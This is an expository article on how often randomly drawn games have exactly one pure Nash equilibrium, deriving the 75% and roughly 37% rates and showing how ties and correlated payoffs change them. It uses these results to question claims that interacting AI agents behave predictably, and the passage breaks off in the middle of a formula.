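# How often random games have a unique pure Nash equilibrium, and what that says about predicting interactions among AI agents

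## What the question asks and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's result depends on what the others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950. In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. Some games have one equilibrium, some have several, and in some every equilibrium requires randomising. Since the late 1950s, mathematicians have studied how common these cases are by assigning payoffs at random and calculating how often a given kind of equilibrium occurs.

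Writers on AI safety apply the same theory to interacting AI agents. *Intro to Multi-Agent Safety* presents it as a way to help predict how agents would behave if they played optimally, and the *Game Theory* chapter of the AI Safety Book uses it to study risks that no single agent would create alone. Together with the counts from random games, this suggests an argument: many random games have exactly one equilibrium in which every player takes a definite action, and such games are predictable, so interacting AI agents should usually settle on an outcome that an observer could have predicted.

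The first premise rests on a calculation that the share of random games with a unique pure Nash equilibrium is 75% for two players with two actions each and falls towards 37% as games grow. Wiese and Heinrich (2020) support the second premise in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, where they call these games "perfectly predictable" because play must converge to the equilibrium. They do not draw the conclusion about AI agents, and their view of complicated situations is close to the opposite. In the journal version of the paper, Wiese and Heinrich (2021) conclude that predictable games become a vanishing share as players or actions multiply, and that using them to model climate change or financial markets will give misleading results.

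### Payoff tables and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs. An action profile is a combination of actions, one per player, and each player has a number, called a payoff, for every action profile. A game with two players and two actions each fits in a table with four cells, one per profile. The first number in a cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row, and the second is the payoff to the player who picks the column. The players choose without consulting each other.

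The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with its usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is the best response in both cases, and by symmetry the same holds for the column player. A pure equilibrium is a profile of definite actions, one for each player, in which every action is a best response to the others. This table has one, mutual defection, although both players would get more if both cooperated. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* points out that letting the players randomise adds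 no equilibrium.

Other tables have two pure equilibria. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on cooperation among AI systems, gives it these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Hare** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

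The best response to Stag is Stag and the best response to Hare is Hare, so (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both pure equilibria. In coordination games like this one, the players want to match each other's choices, but the payoff table alone does not determine which equilibrium they will reach.

In matching pennies each player shows one side of a coin. The row player wins if the sides agree and the column player wins if they differ:

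| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

No cell is a pure equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch. Suppose the players start at heads and heads and take turns best-responding. The column player switches to tails, the row player follows, the column player switches back to heads, and the row player follows again. This returns them to where they started, and such a loop is called a best-response cycle.

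Matching pennies does have an equilibrium if the players can randomise. If each player shows heads half the time, both expect a payoff of zero from either side, so neither can gain by changing. An equilibrium in which at least one player randomises is called a mixed equilibrium. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, pure or mixed. His proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards any action that has a higher expected payoff than the player's current mix. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some combination of mixes unchanged. No player has a better action to shift towards at that combination, so it is an equilibrium.

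A player who randomises in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from every action in the mix, which makes small cases easy to solve. In the Stag Hunt, if the other hunter chooses Stag with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q from Stag and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from Hare. These are equal at q = ½, so there is a third equilibrium in which each hunter chooses by tossing a coin, an odd prediction of what hunters would do. In *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) record two standing complaints about mixed equilibria, that they predict play badly in many games and that there is no satisfactory account of how players would reach them. They write that neither complaint applies to pure equilibria, which is much of the reason for counting those separately.

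### Drawing a game at random

A random two-by-two game has eight payoffs in its table, each drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the bell curve. Larger games have more payoffs, drawn the same way. A probability distribution over games is called an ensemble, and the one with these independent draws is the independent ensemble. Because the payoff distribution is continuous, two payoffs coincide with probability zero, so each player has a single best response to anything the others do, as Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) explain in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*.

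The choice of distribution makes no difference to the number of pure equilibria. A profile is a pure equilibrium if each player's payoff is higher than any other action would give that player against the same opposing choices, so only the order of the payoffs matters, not the size of the differences. If the reward for a shared stag rises from 3 to 9, the Stag Hunt keeps its two pure equilibria, but in its mixed equilibrium each hunter goes for the stag one time in eight instead of one time in two.

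Counting pure equilibria doesn't require even the full ranking of each player's payoffs. If the payoff for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 1 to 4, defecting is still the best response to either action, and mutual defection is still the only pure equilibrium. Mutual defection now gives both players a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, so there is no longer a dilemma, but the count is the same.

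Four comparisons determine the pure Nash equilibria of a two-by-two game: the row player's better action against each column, and the column player's better action against each row. Each comparison is equally likely to go either way, which makes 16 equally likely patterns. With m actions per player, each action has a 1/m chance of being the best response to a given set of opposing choices. *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games* (Heinrich, Jang and colleagues, 2022) relies on this even distribution over best-response patterns when it refers to a "fraction of all games". That fraction describes payoff tables and doesn't measure how often people or machines encounter a given pattern.

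The sizes of payoffs matter when players ignore small gains. Pradelski and Tarbush proved that for any fixed tolerance, however small, almost every random game with enough players has a strategy profile from which no player can gain more than that tolerance by switching.

### Three things "a unique equilibrium" can mean

The phrase covers three properties. First, a game may have exactly one pure equilibrium, whatever mixed equilibria or cycles it also has. The share of such games in an ensemble is the exactly-one rate, and the 75% and 37% figures are both exactly-one rates. Second, a game may have exactly one equilibrium of any kind. Third, it may have one pure equilibrium that play always reaches. To define "always reaches", Wiese and Heinrich let the players revise their actions in a fixed order, each switching to the best response to the others' current actions. They call a game convergent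 if the players eventually stop changing their actions, whatever profile they start from.

Two-by-two games show little of this difference. Ties aside, Germano's *On Some Geometry and Equivalence Classes of Normal Form Games* sorts them into a matching-pennies class, a coordination class and a class with one pure equilibrium. Matching pennies has exactly one equilibrium, which is not pure. In the class with one pure equilibrium, at least one player has an action that is best whatever the other does. That player moves to it and stays, the other responds, and play stops, so there cannot be a second equilibrium or a cycle.

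A third action is enough to make room. In the following table, x is the payoff to a player who picks C while the other picks A or B:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 6, 2 | 2, 6 | 0, x |
| **B** | 2, 6 | 6, 2 | 0, x |
| **C** | x, 0 | x, 0 | 4, 4 |

As long as x is below 6, A and B form a game of matching pennies and C is the best response only to C. The only pure equilibrium is (C, C), but if both players start with A or B and keep switching to their best responses, they cycle through those four cells forever. If x is 1, the game also has two mixed equilibria, and in one of them both players choose between A and B with equal probability and get an average payoff of 4. If x is 5, C gives a payoff above 4 against a player who mixes this way, both mixed equilibria disappear, and (C, C) is the only equilibrium, pure or mixed. The cycle still exists because the best response to A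 alone or B alone still gives a payoff of 6.

A game can also have a mixed equilibrium even when best responses always converge. If x is 1 for the column player, and C gives the row player 7 against A and −10 against B, best responses now lead to (C, C) from every starting point. The coin-tossing equilibrium remains, because C would give the row player an average of −1.5 against the column player's coin toss.

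With three or more players, the order in which players revise their actions can also determine whether they reach an equilibrium. Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium. From one starting profile, players who revise in the fixed order 1, 2, 3 cycle through four profiles forever. If a random draw picks who revises at each step, they eventually leave the cycle and reach the equilibrium.

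The second premise of the argument about AI agents mixes these meanings. Wiese and Heinrich's abstract refers to games with a unique pure equilibrium, which seems to mean the exactly-one rate, but their formula gives the share of games that have a unique pure equilibrium and are also convergent. As games get larger, that share goes to zero, while the exactly-one rate levels off near 37%.

### What the argument has to establish

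The argument works only if a large share of games have a property that is relevant to what players do. A figure of 75% for the smallest games is of limited use if the agents have dozens of actions, or if games with the property can still contain cycles.

It also needs players to end up at the equilibrium. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, explain that an equilibrium can be read as advice that perfectly rational players could work out for themselves, as a resting point for players who adjust to one another, or as a self-enforcing agreement. Each reading requires something that isn't in the payoff table, whether that is the ability to calculate, a learning process that leads to equilibrium, or a way of reaching the agreement. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, show that no learning process meeting a few minimal conditions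 is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium. The adjustment rule in Nash's own proof is one example of this failure.

Wiese and Heinrich offer the Prisoner's Dilemma as their example of a perfectly predictable game, which is an awkward choice. Holt and Roth recount that the mathematicians Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood first ran the game at the RAND Corporation in January 1950 to show that the equilibrium might predict behaviour badly, and that players then and in many later experiments often managed some cooperation. (Dresher later worked out how often large random games have a pure equilibrium, in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games* (1968).) Language models do not reliably defect either; in the scenarios of *The Multi-Agent Minefield* they reached mutual cooperation 44% of the time. A defender of the equilibrium can reply that people who care about fairness have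 different payoffs from the ones in the experimenter's table, and so are playing a different game. That may well be right, but then predicting what players will do requires knowing which game they are in.

Finally, the rate carries over to the games AI agents play only if those games resemble draws from the ensemble, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. A continuous draw never produces ties, but ties are common once payoffs are ranks. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a classification of two-by-two games, counts 726 distinct rank-ordered games, of which 648 contain a tie. Players' interests are also often aligned or opposed, and Karelas and colleagues find that such relations between payoffs change the typical pattern of cycles considerably. When two agents bid for the same lamp in an online auction, their payoffs come from the auction's rules and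 the lamp's value to each of them, not from a random draw.

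## Counting pure equilibria when payoffs are independent

The 75% and 37% figures are for the independent ensemble. Interest in this ensemble grew out of A. J. Goldman's 1957 finding that a random game with many actions almost never has a pure equilibrium when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Dresher, working at RAND on a project for the US Air Force, had hoped pure equilibria would be more common, because mixed equilibria are usually hard to compute and decision-makers dislike leaving a choice to chance. He reports a conjecture that pure equilibria would be just as rare in random games in general. The calculation that refutes this conjecture also gives the probability of exactly one pure equilibrium.

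### Why the average number is always one

In a game with n players and m actions each, an action profile is a pure equilibrium if each player's action is the best of their m actions against what the others are doing. For any one player, this has probability 1/m. The n conditions concern different players' payoffs, which are drawn independently, so they all hold with probability (1/m)^n, or m^(−n). The game has m^n profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is m^n × m^(−n) = 1.

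The result doesn't depend on n or m. Powers (1990), in *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*, points out that it also holds when players have different numbers of actions, because the product of those numbers cancels in the same way. She adds that her results do not need the full symmetry of the ensemble, only that each of a player's actions is equally likely to be the best once the other players' choices are fixed. An opponent's move could raise or lower all of a player's payoffs by a large amount without changing the count.

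Very different sets of games can average one pure equilibrium per game. Every game could have exactly one, or half could have none and half could have two. Finding how often a game has exactly one requires knowing how the equilibria are spread across games.

### The exact count for two players

With two players, each profile is a cell in a table with m rows and m columns. Two cells in the same column can't both be pure equilibria, because the row player would then have two best responses to one column, and without ties there is only one. The same argument applied to the column player rules out two pure equilibria in the same row. The pure equilibria therefore sit in different rows and different columns, like rooks on a chessboard that do not attack each other. Dresher proved that, for any number of players, any two pure equilibria differ in the actions of at least two players.

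In an m×m game, j cells with no two in the same row or column are all equilibria exactly when, in each cell, each player's action is a best response to the other's. These 2j conditions involve separate sets of payoffs, so they are independent. Each holds with probability 1/m, so all of them hold with probability m^(−2j).

It remains to count the ways of choosing the cells. There are C(m, j) ways to pick j rows out of m, as many ways to pick j columns, and j! ways to pair the rows with the columns. Multiplying the number of choices by the probability gives

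S_j = C(m, j)² × j! / m^(2j).

S_1 is the expected number of pure equilibria, which is 1. S_2 is the expected number of pairs of pure equilibria in the same game, S_3 the expected number of triples, and so on. The method of inclusion and exclusion turns these averages into probabilities:

P(exactly k) = Σ_{j≥k} (−1)^(j−k) × C(j, k) × S_j, with S_0 = 1.

For k = 1, the sum is S_1 − 2S_2 + 3S_3 − 4S_4 + ⋯. A game with one pure equilibrium contributes 1 to S_1 and nothing to the later terms. A game with two contributes 2 to S_1 and 1 to S_2, so its total is 2 − 2 = 0. A game with three contributes 3 to S_1, 3 to S_2 (it contains three pairs) and 1 to S_3, so its total is 3 − 6 + 3 = 0. The total is also zero for every game with more than three, so only games with exactly one pure equilibrium add to the sum.

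In *The Probability of an Equilibrium Point* (1968), Goldberg, Goldman and Newman were the first to find the probability that a random two-player game has at least one pure equilibrium. Dresher credits them with the result. Powers gave an explicit two-player solution in 1986. Stanford's *A Note on the Probability of k Pure Nash Equilibria* (1995) derived the exact probability of each possible number of pure equilibria.

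When each player has two actions, two pure equilibria must be in different rows and columns, which means they lie on one of the table's two diagonals. Both cells of a given diagonal are equilibria with probability 1/16, so S_2 = 2/16 = 1/8. Three equilibria are impossible, so the probability of exactly two is 1/8, of exactly one is 1 − 2/8 = 3/4, and of none is 1 − 1 + 1/8 = 1/8.

A short calculation confirms the 75%. The row player has an action that is best against both columns with probability 1/2, since the best action against one column is also best against the other half the time. The same is true of the column player. At least one of them therefore has such an action with probability 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and these are exactly the two-by-two games with one pure equilibrium. The remaining quarter, where neither player has one, is split evenly between coordination games and versions of matching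 pennies.

**Three actions each.** Each player now has three best responses to specify, with three possibilities for each, so there are 3^6 = 729 equally likely patterns. A three-by-three table contains 18 pairs of cells in different rows and columns. Each pair has probability 1/81, which makes S_2 = 18/81 = 162/729. It contains six such triples, so S_3 = 6/729. Counting in patterns out of 729:

- three pure equilibria: 6
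- exactly two: 162 − 3 × 6 = 144
- exactly one: 729 − 2 × 162 + 3 × 6 = 423
- none: 729 − 729 + 162 − 6 = 156

The exactly-one rate is 423/729, or 58.0%. A third action for each player has already cost 17 percentage points.

Larger tables need more terms but no new ideas. For ten actions each, S_2 is 0.405, S_3 is 0.0864 and S_4 is about 0.0106, and the exactly-one rate comes to 41.0%. The formula gives these values:

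| Actions per player | No pure equilibrium | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 58.0% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 25.8% | 50.6% | 23.5% |
| 5 | 28.3% | 46.9% | 24.8% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| 30 | 35.5% | 38.1% | 26.4% |
| 100 | 36.4% | 37.2% | 26.4% |

*Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (2017) provides an independent check by counting best-response patterns recursively and by simulating games with random payoffs. Both methods put the share of games without a pure equilibrium at 36% when each player has 30 actions, consistent with the 35.5% in the table.

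The rate falls mostly at small numbers of actions, dropping by 28 points between two actions and five but by only four between ten and a hundred. It falls because the average number of pure equilibria stays at one while the spread around it grows. In a two-player game, the standard deviation of that number is exactly 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two actions and 0.9 for ten. Larger games have more room for several equilibria, and since the average can't rise, more games must have none.

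### Exactly one equilibrium of any kind

If mixed equilibria also count, the probability that a random two-by-two game has a unique equilibrium rises from 3/4 to 7/8. The 3/4 of games with exactly one pure equilibrium have no mixed one, as already seen. The 1/8 with no pure equilibrium have exactly one mixed equilibrium, because each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between two actions, which gives one equation in one unknown.

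The last 1/8 are the coordination games, such as the Stag Hunt, where tossing a coin was a third equilibrium beside the two pure ones. Apart from exceptional cases of probability zero, a finite game has an odd number of equilibria, so a game with two pure equilibria must have at least one more. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) start from this fact in *Best-response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*. *A bound on the proportion of pure strategy equilibria in generic games* (1993) gives the sharper result that at least α of a game's 2α + 1 equilibria are mixed, so a game with k pure equilibria has at least k − 1 mixed ones.

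The step from 3/4 to 7/8 doesn't extend simply to larger games, because counting best-response patterns isn't enough to determine how many mixed equilibria they have.

### Three or more players

With three players and two actions each, the eight profiles are the corners of a cube. Each of the twelve edges joins two profiles that differ in one player's action, and an arrow along the edge points to the profile that player prefers. In the independent ensemble, every arrow is equally likely to point either way, so all 2^12 = 4,096 arrangements of arrows are equally likely. A pure equilibrium is a corner that all three adjoining arrows point to, which graph theorists call a sink.

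Two neighbouring corners can't both be sinks, because the arrow between them points away from one. Two corners that are not neighbours have no edge in common, so whether one is a sink has no influence on the other. The calculation therefore needs only the number of ways to choose corners with no two adjacent:

- 8 single corners, each a sink with probability 1/8
- 16 pairs (28 pairs in all, minus the 12 that share an edge), each with probability 1/64
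- 8 triples, each with probability 1/512
- 2 sets of four, each with probability 1/4,096

In units of 1/4,096, these give S_1 = 4,096, S_2 = 1,024, S_3 = 64 and S_4 = 2. The number of cases with exactly one pure equilibrium is 4,096 − 2 × 1,024 + 3 × 64 − 4 × 2 = 2,232, or 54.5% of the total. Of the other cases, 962 have no pure equilibrium, 844 have two, 56 have three and 2 have four.

Dresher's formulas agree with the count of pairs. For three players with a, b and c actions, his formula is abc(abc − a − b − c + 2)/2, which equals 16 when each player has two actions. Wiese and Heinrich counted only convergent games and also found 56 with three pure equilibria and 2 with four. They found 1,984 with one pure equilibrium, rather than 2,232, because they left out games that also contain a cycle.

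For four players with two actions each, the same procedure on a four-dimensional cube gives a 45.2% chance of exactly one pure equilibrium. Exact calculation gets harder for larger games. Dresher says his recursion becomes more cumbersome at each step, and Mimun and colleagues call exact results cumbersome in general. Most of the literature therefore studies limits.

### The limit in large games

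The two-player formula shows where the 37% comes from. Writing out the binomial coefficients gives

S_j = (1/j!) × [(1 − 1/m)(1 − 2/m) … (1 − (j−1)/m)]².

As m grows, everything in the square brackets approaches 1, and S_j approaches 1/j!. Inclusion and exclusion then gives

P(exactly k) → (1/k!) × (1 − 1 + 1/2 − 1/6 + 1/24 − …) = 1/(k! × e),

where e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson distribution with mean 1, the standard description of how many rare and nearly independent events occur when one is expected on average. A large game offers many profiles, each with a tiny chance of being an equilibrium, and profiles seldom interfere with one another.

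Since 0! and 1! both equal 1, games with no pure equilibrium and games with exactly one each make up 1/e, or 36.8%, of games in the limit. Of all games, 18.4% have two pure equilibria, 6.1% have three and 1.9% have four or more, for a total of 26.4% with several. When two players each have m actions and m is moderately large, the share of games with exactly one approaches its limit from above, at about (1/e)(1 + 1/m), and the share with none approaches it from below, at about (1/e)(1 − 1/m).

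This considerably weakens the first premise of the argument about AI agents. In two-by-two games, the smallest, having exactly one pure equilibrium is six times as common as having none, but in large games the two are equally common. Among games with at least one pure equilibrium, 86% of two-by-two games have exactly one, compared with 58% of large games.

Goldberg, Goldman and Newman proved that the share of two-player games with at least one pure equilibrium tends to 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as the number of actions available to each player grows. Dresher extended this to any fixed number of players in a 1968 memorandum, published as a journal article in 1970. His formula implies that more than a third of large games have no pure equilibrium, so he goes further than his theorem when he remarks in the preface that for players with many strategies "a mixed strategy is rarely an optimal one".

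Powers found the full distribution of the number of pure equilibria, from which the 63.2% follows. If two profiles differ in the actions of two or more players, whether each is an equilibrium depends on separate payoff comparisons, so the two events are independent. If they differ in only one player's action, they can't both be equilibria. Each profile is therefore dependent on only n(m − 1) others. Powers then applied a 1975 theorem by Louis Chen, which implies that the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution if a profile and these neighbours together make up a vanishing fraction of all the game's profiles.

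That fraction is also a guide to how quickly a game approaches its limit. It is 19 profiles in 100 with two players and ten actions each, and 11 in 1,024 with ten players and two actions each, where the exactly-one rate is already down to about 37.0%. Adding players brings a game to its limit much faster than adding actions, because each new player with two actions doubles the number of profiles but gives each profile only one more neighbour.

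Powers let the number of actions grow. *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2025) credits the Poisson limit for a growing number of players to Arratia, Goldstein and Gordon, who worked on general methods for approximating counts of rare events around 1990. *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* (Rinott and Scarsini, 2000) treats growth in players and actions together, and also allows payoffs to depend on each other.

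#### Which quantities have to grow

Heinrich and colleagues state that the Poisson limit holds when the product of the players' numbers of actions, leaving out the largest, goes to infinity. This happens if the number of players grows without bound or if at least two players' numbers of actions do. Dresher had noticed that it was enough for two players' action sets to grow for his theorem to hold.

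The exactly-one rate approaches 37% only when both players' numbers of actions grow. Suppose the row player has two actions and the column player has m. Then no game can have more than two pure equilibria, S_2 = (1 − 1/m)/4, and the exactly-one rate is 1/2 + 1/(2m). This rate is 75% for m = 2 and falls towards 50% as m grows, reaching 50.05% at m = 1,000.

Powers explains the general case in which one player's action set grows. Call a combination of choices by all the other players a compound strategy, and let there be M of them. When the player has a huge number of actions, the best responses to the M compound strategies are almost certainly all different. This leaves M candidate profiles, each of which is an equilibrium with probability 1/M, independently of the rest. The number of pure equilibria is therefore distributed like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with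 probability 1/M. The chance of exactly one pure equilibrium is 50% for M = 2, 44.4% for M = 3, and 38.7% for M = 10. So when an agent with few actions faces one with very many, the base rate for a unique pure equilibrium is between 37% and 50%, depending on how many actions the first agent has.

#### Payoffs at the equilibria

Random games can also be used to study how good the equilibria are, which the count doesn't measure. Quattropani and Scarsini (2020), in *Efficiency of Equilibria in Games with Random Payoffs*, proved that when a random game with many players and two actions per player has pure equilibria, the average payoff per player is nearly the same in all of them. This average is close to the expected value of the larger of two draws from the payoff distribution, because each player in equilibrium gets the better of two random payoffs.

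If payoffs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, this average is about 0.56. The highest such average for any profile in the game is about 1.18. An observer who can't tell which of several equilibria the players will reach can still predict that, if they reach one, their average payoff will be about half as far above the mean as the best they could have achieved together.

### What changes when payoffs can tie

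All these rates assume that no two payoffs are equal. If payoffs are still independent but can tie, a player may have several best responses to the same choices by the other players, and pure equilibria no longer have to lie in different rows and columns.

The effect is large even in the smallest games. If every payoff in a two-by-two game is a win or a loss with equal probability, a player's two actions tie half the time against any given action by the opponent. Only 11 in 64 of these games, or 17.2%, have exactly one pure equilibrium. Fewer than 1% have none, and 82% have two or more.

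In *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games*, Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues (2019) studied how the number of pure equilibria changes as players are added. If each player has two actions and two payoffs tie with probability α, an action is at least as good as the alternative with probability (1 + α)/2. The expected number of pure equilibria among n players is therefore 2^n × ((1 + α)/2)^n = (1 + α)^n. This equals 1 only if α is zero. For any positive α it grows exponentially, and Amiet and colleagues proved that the actual number stays close to this average in large games. They also simulated 100 games with win-or-lose payoffs at each size from 2 to 15 players, and the averages followed 1.5^n. With 15 players, a typical game has more than 400 pure equilibria, and the probability of having exactly one is close to zero.

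Powers had also allowed ties and still found the Poisson limit with mean 1, because ties for the best response become rare in her model as the players' actions multiply. Each payoff is a whole number between 1 and the number of profiles in the game, so the range of possible payoffs expands quickly as actions are added. Pradelski and Tarbush give the general rule for a growing number of players. The Poisson limit still holds if the set of possible payoffs grows faster than the number of players, but the number of pure equilibria explodes if the set grows more slowly.

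When each of n players has two actions, the formula of Amiet and colleagues gives a mean of (1 + α)^n pure equilibria, where α is the probability that two payoffs tie. If payoffs are equally likely to take any of K values, α is 1/K and the mean is (1 + 1/K)^n, or roughly e^(n/K). This stays near 1 only when K is much larger than n. A hundred players who score outcomes from 1 to 5 would have about 83 million pure equilibria on average.

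## How the count changes when payoffs are related

The rates of 75% and 37% depend on drawing every payoff independently. In many familiar games, the payoffs are related. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, both players have the same payoffs once their roles are swapped, and in matching pennies one player's gain is the other's loss. Requiring random games to have relations like these changes how often they have exactly one pure equilibrium, in some cases to zero.

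### Five ways to relate two players' payoffs

Karelas and colleagues compare five ensembles of two-player games with m actions per player. Call the table of the row player's payoffs A and the table of the column player's payoffs B. The entries of A are always independent draws from one continuous distribution. The ensembles differ in B:

- Independent: B is a separate set of draws.
- Symmetric: the column player's payoff in row i and column j equals the row player's payoff in row j and column i, so the game looks the same from both seats.
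- Antisymmetric: as in the symmetric case, but with the sign reversed.
- Zero-sum: B = −A, so one player's gain is the other's loss.
- Common-interest: B = A.

| Ensemble | Mean number of pure equilibria | Exactly-one rate, 2 actions | Exactly-one rate, 3 actions | Exactly-one rate, large games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 75.0% | 58.0% | 36.8% |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/m | 50.0% | 33.3% | 22.3% |
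| Antisymmetric | 1 − 1/m | 50.0% | 47.2% | 36.8% |
| Zero-sum | (m!)²/(2m − 1)! | 66.7% | 30.0% | 0% (no equilibrium) |
| Common-interest | m²/(2m − 1) | 66.7% | 30.0% | 0% (many equilibria) |

#### Two actions each

Except in the independent ensemble, the four entries of A determine a two-by-two game. The first row contains a and b, and the second contains c and d. These entries can be ranked in 24 orders, all equally likely.

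In a common-interest game, a cell is a pure equilibrium if its payoff is the highest in its row and its column. The cell with the highest payoff overall is therefore always an equilibrium. The diagonally opposite cell is the only other candidate, and it is an equilibrium only if it has the second-highest payoff. This happens in 8 of the 24 possible orders of the four payoffs, so the other 16, or 2/3, have exactly one pure equilibrium.

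In a zero-sum game, the row player wants a high entry and the column player a low one. If the two highest entries share a row or a column, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, and there is one pure equilibrium. If they lie on a diagonal, the game is a version of matching pennies and has no pure equilibrium. The rate is again 2/3, and the exceptions are the same 8 orders that give two equilibria when the players' interests coincide.

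The pure equilibria of a symmetric two-by-two game depend only on how a compares with c and b with d, because the column player's best responses mirror the row player's. Each of the four combinations covers 6 of the 24 possible payoff orders. If a > c and b > d, the first action is always best for both players, and if c > a and d > b, the second is. These two cases have one equilibrium each and include the Prisoner's Dilemma. If a > c and d > b, both players want to match, as in the Stag Hunt, and there are two equilibria. If c > a and b > d, both want to differ, which also gives two. Half of the orders therefore give exactly one pure equilibrium, and a symmetric two-by-two game always has at least one.

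The same two comparisons determine the number of pure equilibria in antisymmetric games. If both go the same way, each player has an action that is always best, so there is one pure equilibrium. If they go opposite ways, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so there is none. The probability of a unique pure equilibrium is therefore 1/2 here too.

#### Large games

A zero-sum game without ties never has more than one pure equilibrium, so the share of games with exactly one equals the mean number of equilibria per game. For a cell to be an equilibrium, the row player's payoff there must be higher than the other m − 1 in its column and lower than the other m − 1 in its row. These 2m − 1 payoffs, including the cell's own, can be ordered in (2m − 1)! ways, and ((m − 1)!)² of those orders meet the condition. Multiplying that fraction by the number of cells, m², gives a rate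 of (m!)²/(2m − 1)!. For large m, each extra action per player cuts the rate by about three quarters. With ten actions each, about one zero-sum game in 9,200 has a pure equilibrium.

In *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, Berg and Weigt note that a random zero-sum game has a single equilibrium once mixed ones count. In large games that equilibrium is almost always mixed, so the share of games with exactly one pure equilibrium goes to zero, while the share with exactly one equilibrium of any kind stays at 100%.

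Common-interest games tend to have too many pure equilibria rather than too few. If each player has m actions, a cell is an equilibrium when its payoff is the highest of the 2m − 1 in its row and column, so the mean number of equilibria is m²/(2m − 1), or roughly m/2. The standard deviation is only about √(m/8). A game with 100 actions per player therefore typically has about 50 pure equilibria, with a standard deviation of about 3.5.

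The exactly-one rate follows from the method of inclusion and exclusion used for independent payoffs. Choose j cells in different rows and columns. Their rows and columns cover j(2m − j) cells, and if all j are equilibria, the highest payoff in this area must be in one of them, which has probability 1/(2m − j). The same reasoning applies to the remaining j − 1 cells, then to j − 2, and so on. This gives

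S_j = C(m, j)² × j! × (2m − 1 − j)!/(2m − 1)!.

The alternating sum S_1 − 2S_2 + 3S_3 − ⋯ then comes to (m!)²/(2m − 1)!, the same as the zero-sum rate. With ten actions each, one common-interest game in 9,200 has exactly one pure equilibrium, but the average number is 5.3. So you can't tell from the exactly-one rate alone whether the players have no pure equilibrium or have many and must coordinate on the same one.

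In a symmetric game, both players have the same best response to any given action, so the pure equilibria depend only on the rule that assigns each action a best response. If an action is its own best response, both players choosing it is an equilibrium. All other pure equilibria come in mirror-image pairs, because if (i, j) is an equilibrium, so is (j, i). A symmetric game therefore has a unique pure equilibrium when exactly one action is its own best response and there are no mirror-image pairs. With three actions, 9 of the 27 possible rules meet this condition.

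Stanford proved in *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (1996) that, as the number of actions in a random symmetric game grows, the number of equilibria in which both players choose the same action approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. Equilibria in which they choose different actions come in mirror-image pairs, and the number of pairs approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2. A unique pure equilibrium requires one same-action equilibrium and no pairs, so its limiting probability is e^(−1) × e^(−1/2) = e^(−1.5), or 22.3%, compared with 36.8% for independent payoffs. The probability of at least one pure equilibrium is 77.7%, compared with 63.2% for independent payoffs.

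In an antisymmetric game, the players can't both choose the same action in equilibrium, because one entry of A would have to be both the highest and the lowest in its column. Each of the other m(m − 1) cells is an equilibrium with probability 1/m², so the mean number of equilibria is 1 − 1/m. For three actions, S_1, S_2 and S_3 are 2/3, 1/9 and 1/108, and the exactly-one rate is 17/36. Karelas and colleagues prove that as m grows, the number of pure equilibria approaches the same Poisson distribution as for independent payoffs, despite the strict relation between payoffs, so the exactly-one rate falls toward 36.8%.

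### Partly shared interests

Most pairs of players have interests that are neither identical nor opposed. To model this, Mimun and colleagues start with independent payoffs, then give the column player the row player's payoff in each cell with probability p. At p = 0 all payoffs are independent, and at p = 1 every game is a common-interest game.

A cell with a shared payoff is an equilibrium if that payoff exceeds 2m − 2 others, which has probability 1/(2m − 1). An ordinary cell still needs two separate payoffs to be the best of m, which has probability 1/m². The mean number of pure equilibria is therefore

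p × m²/(2m − 1) + (1 − p).

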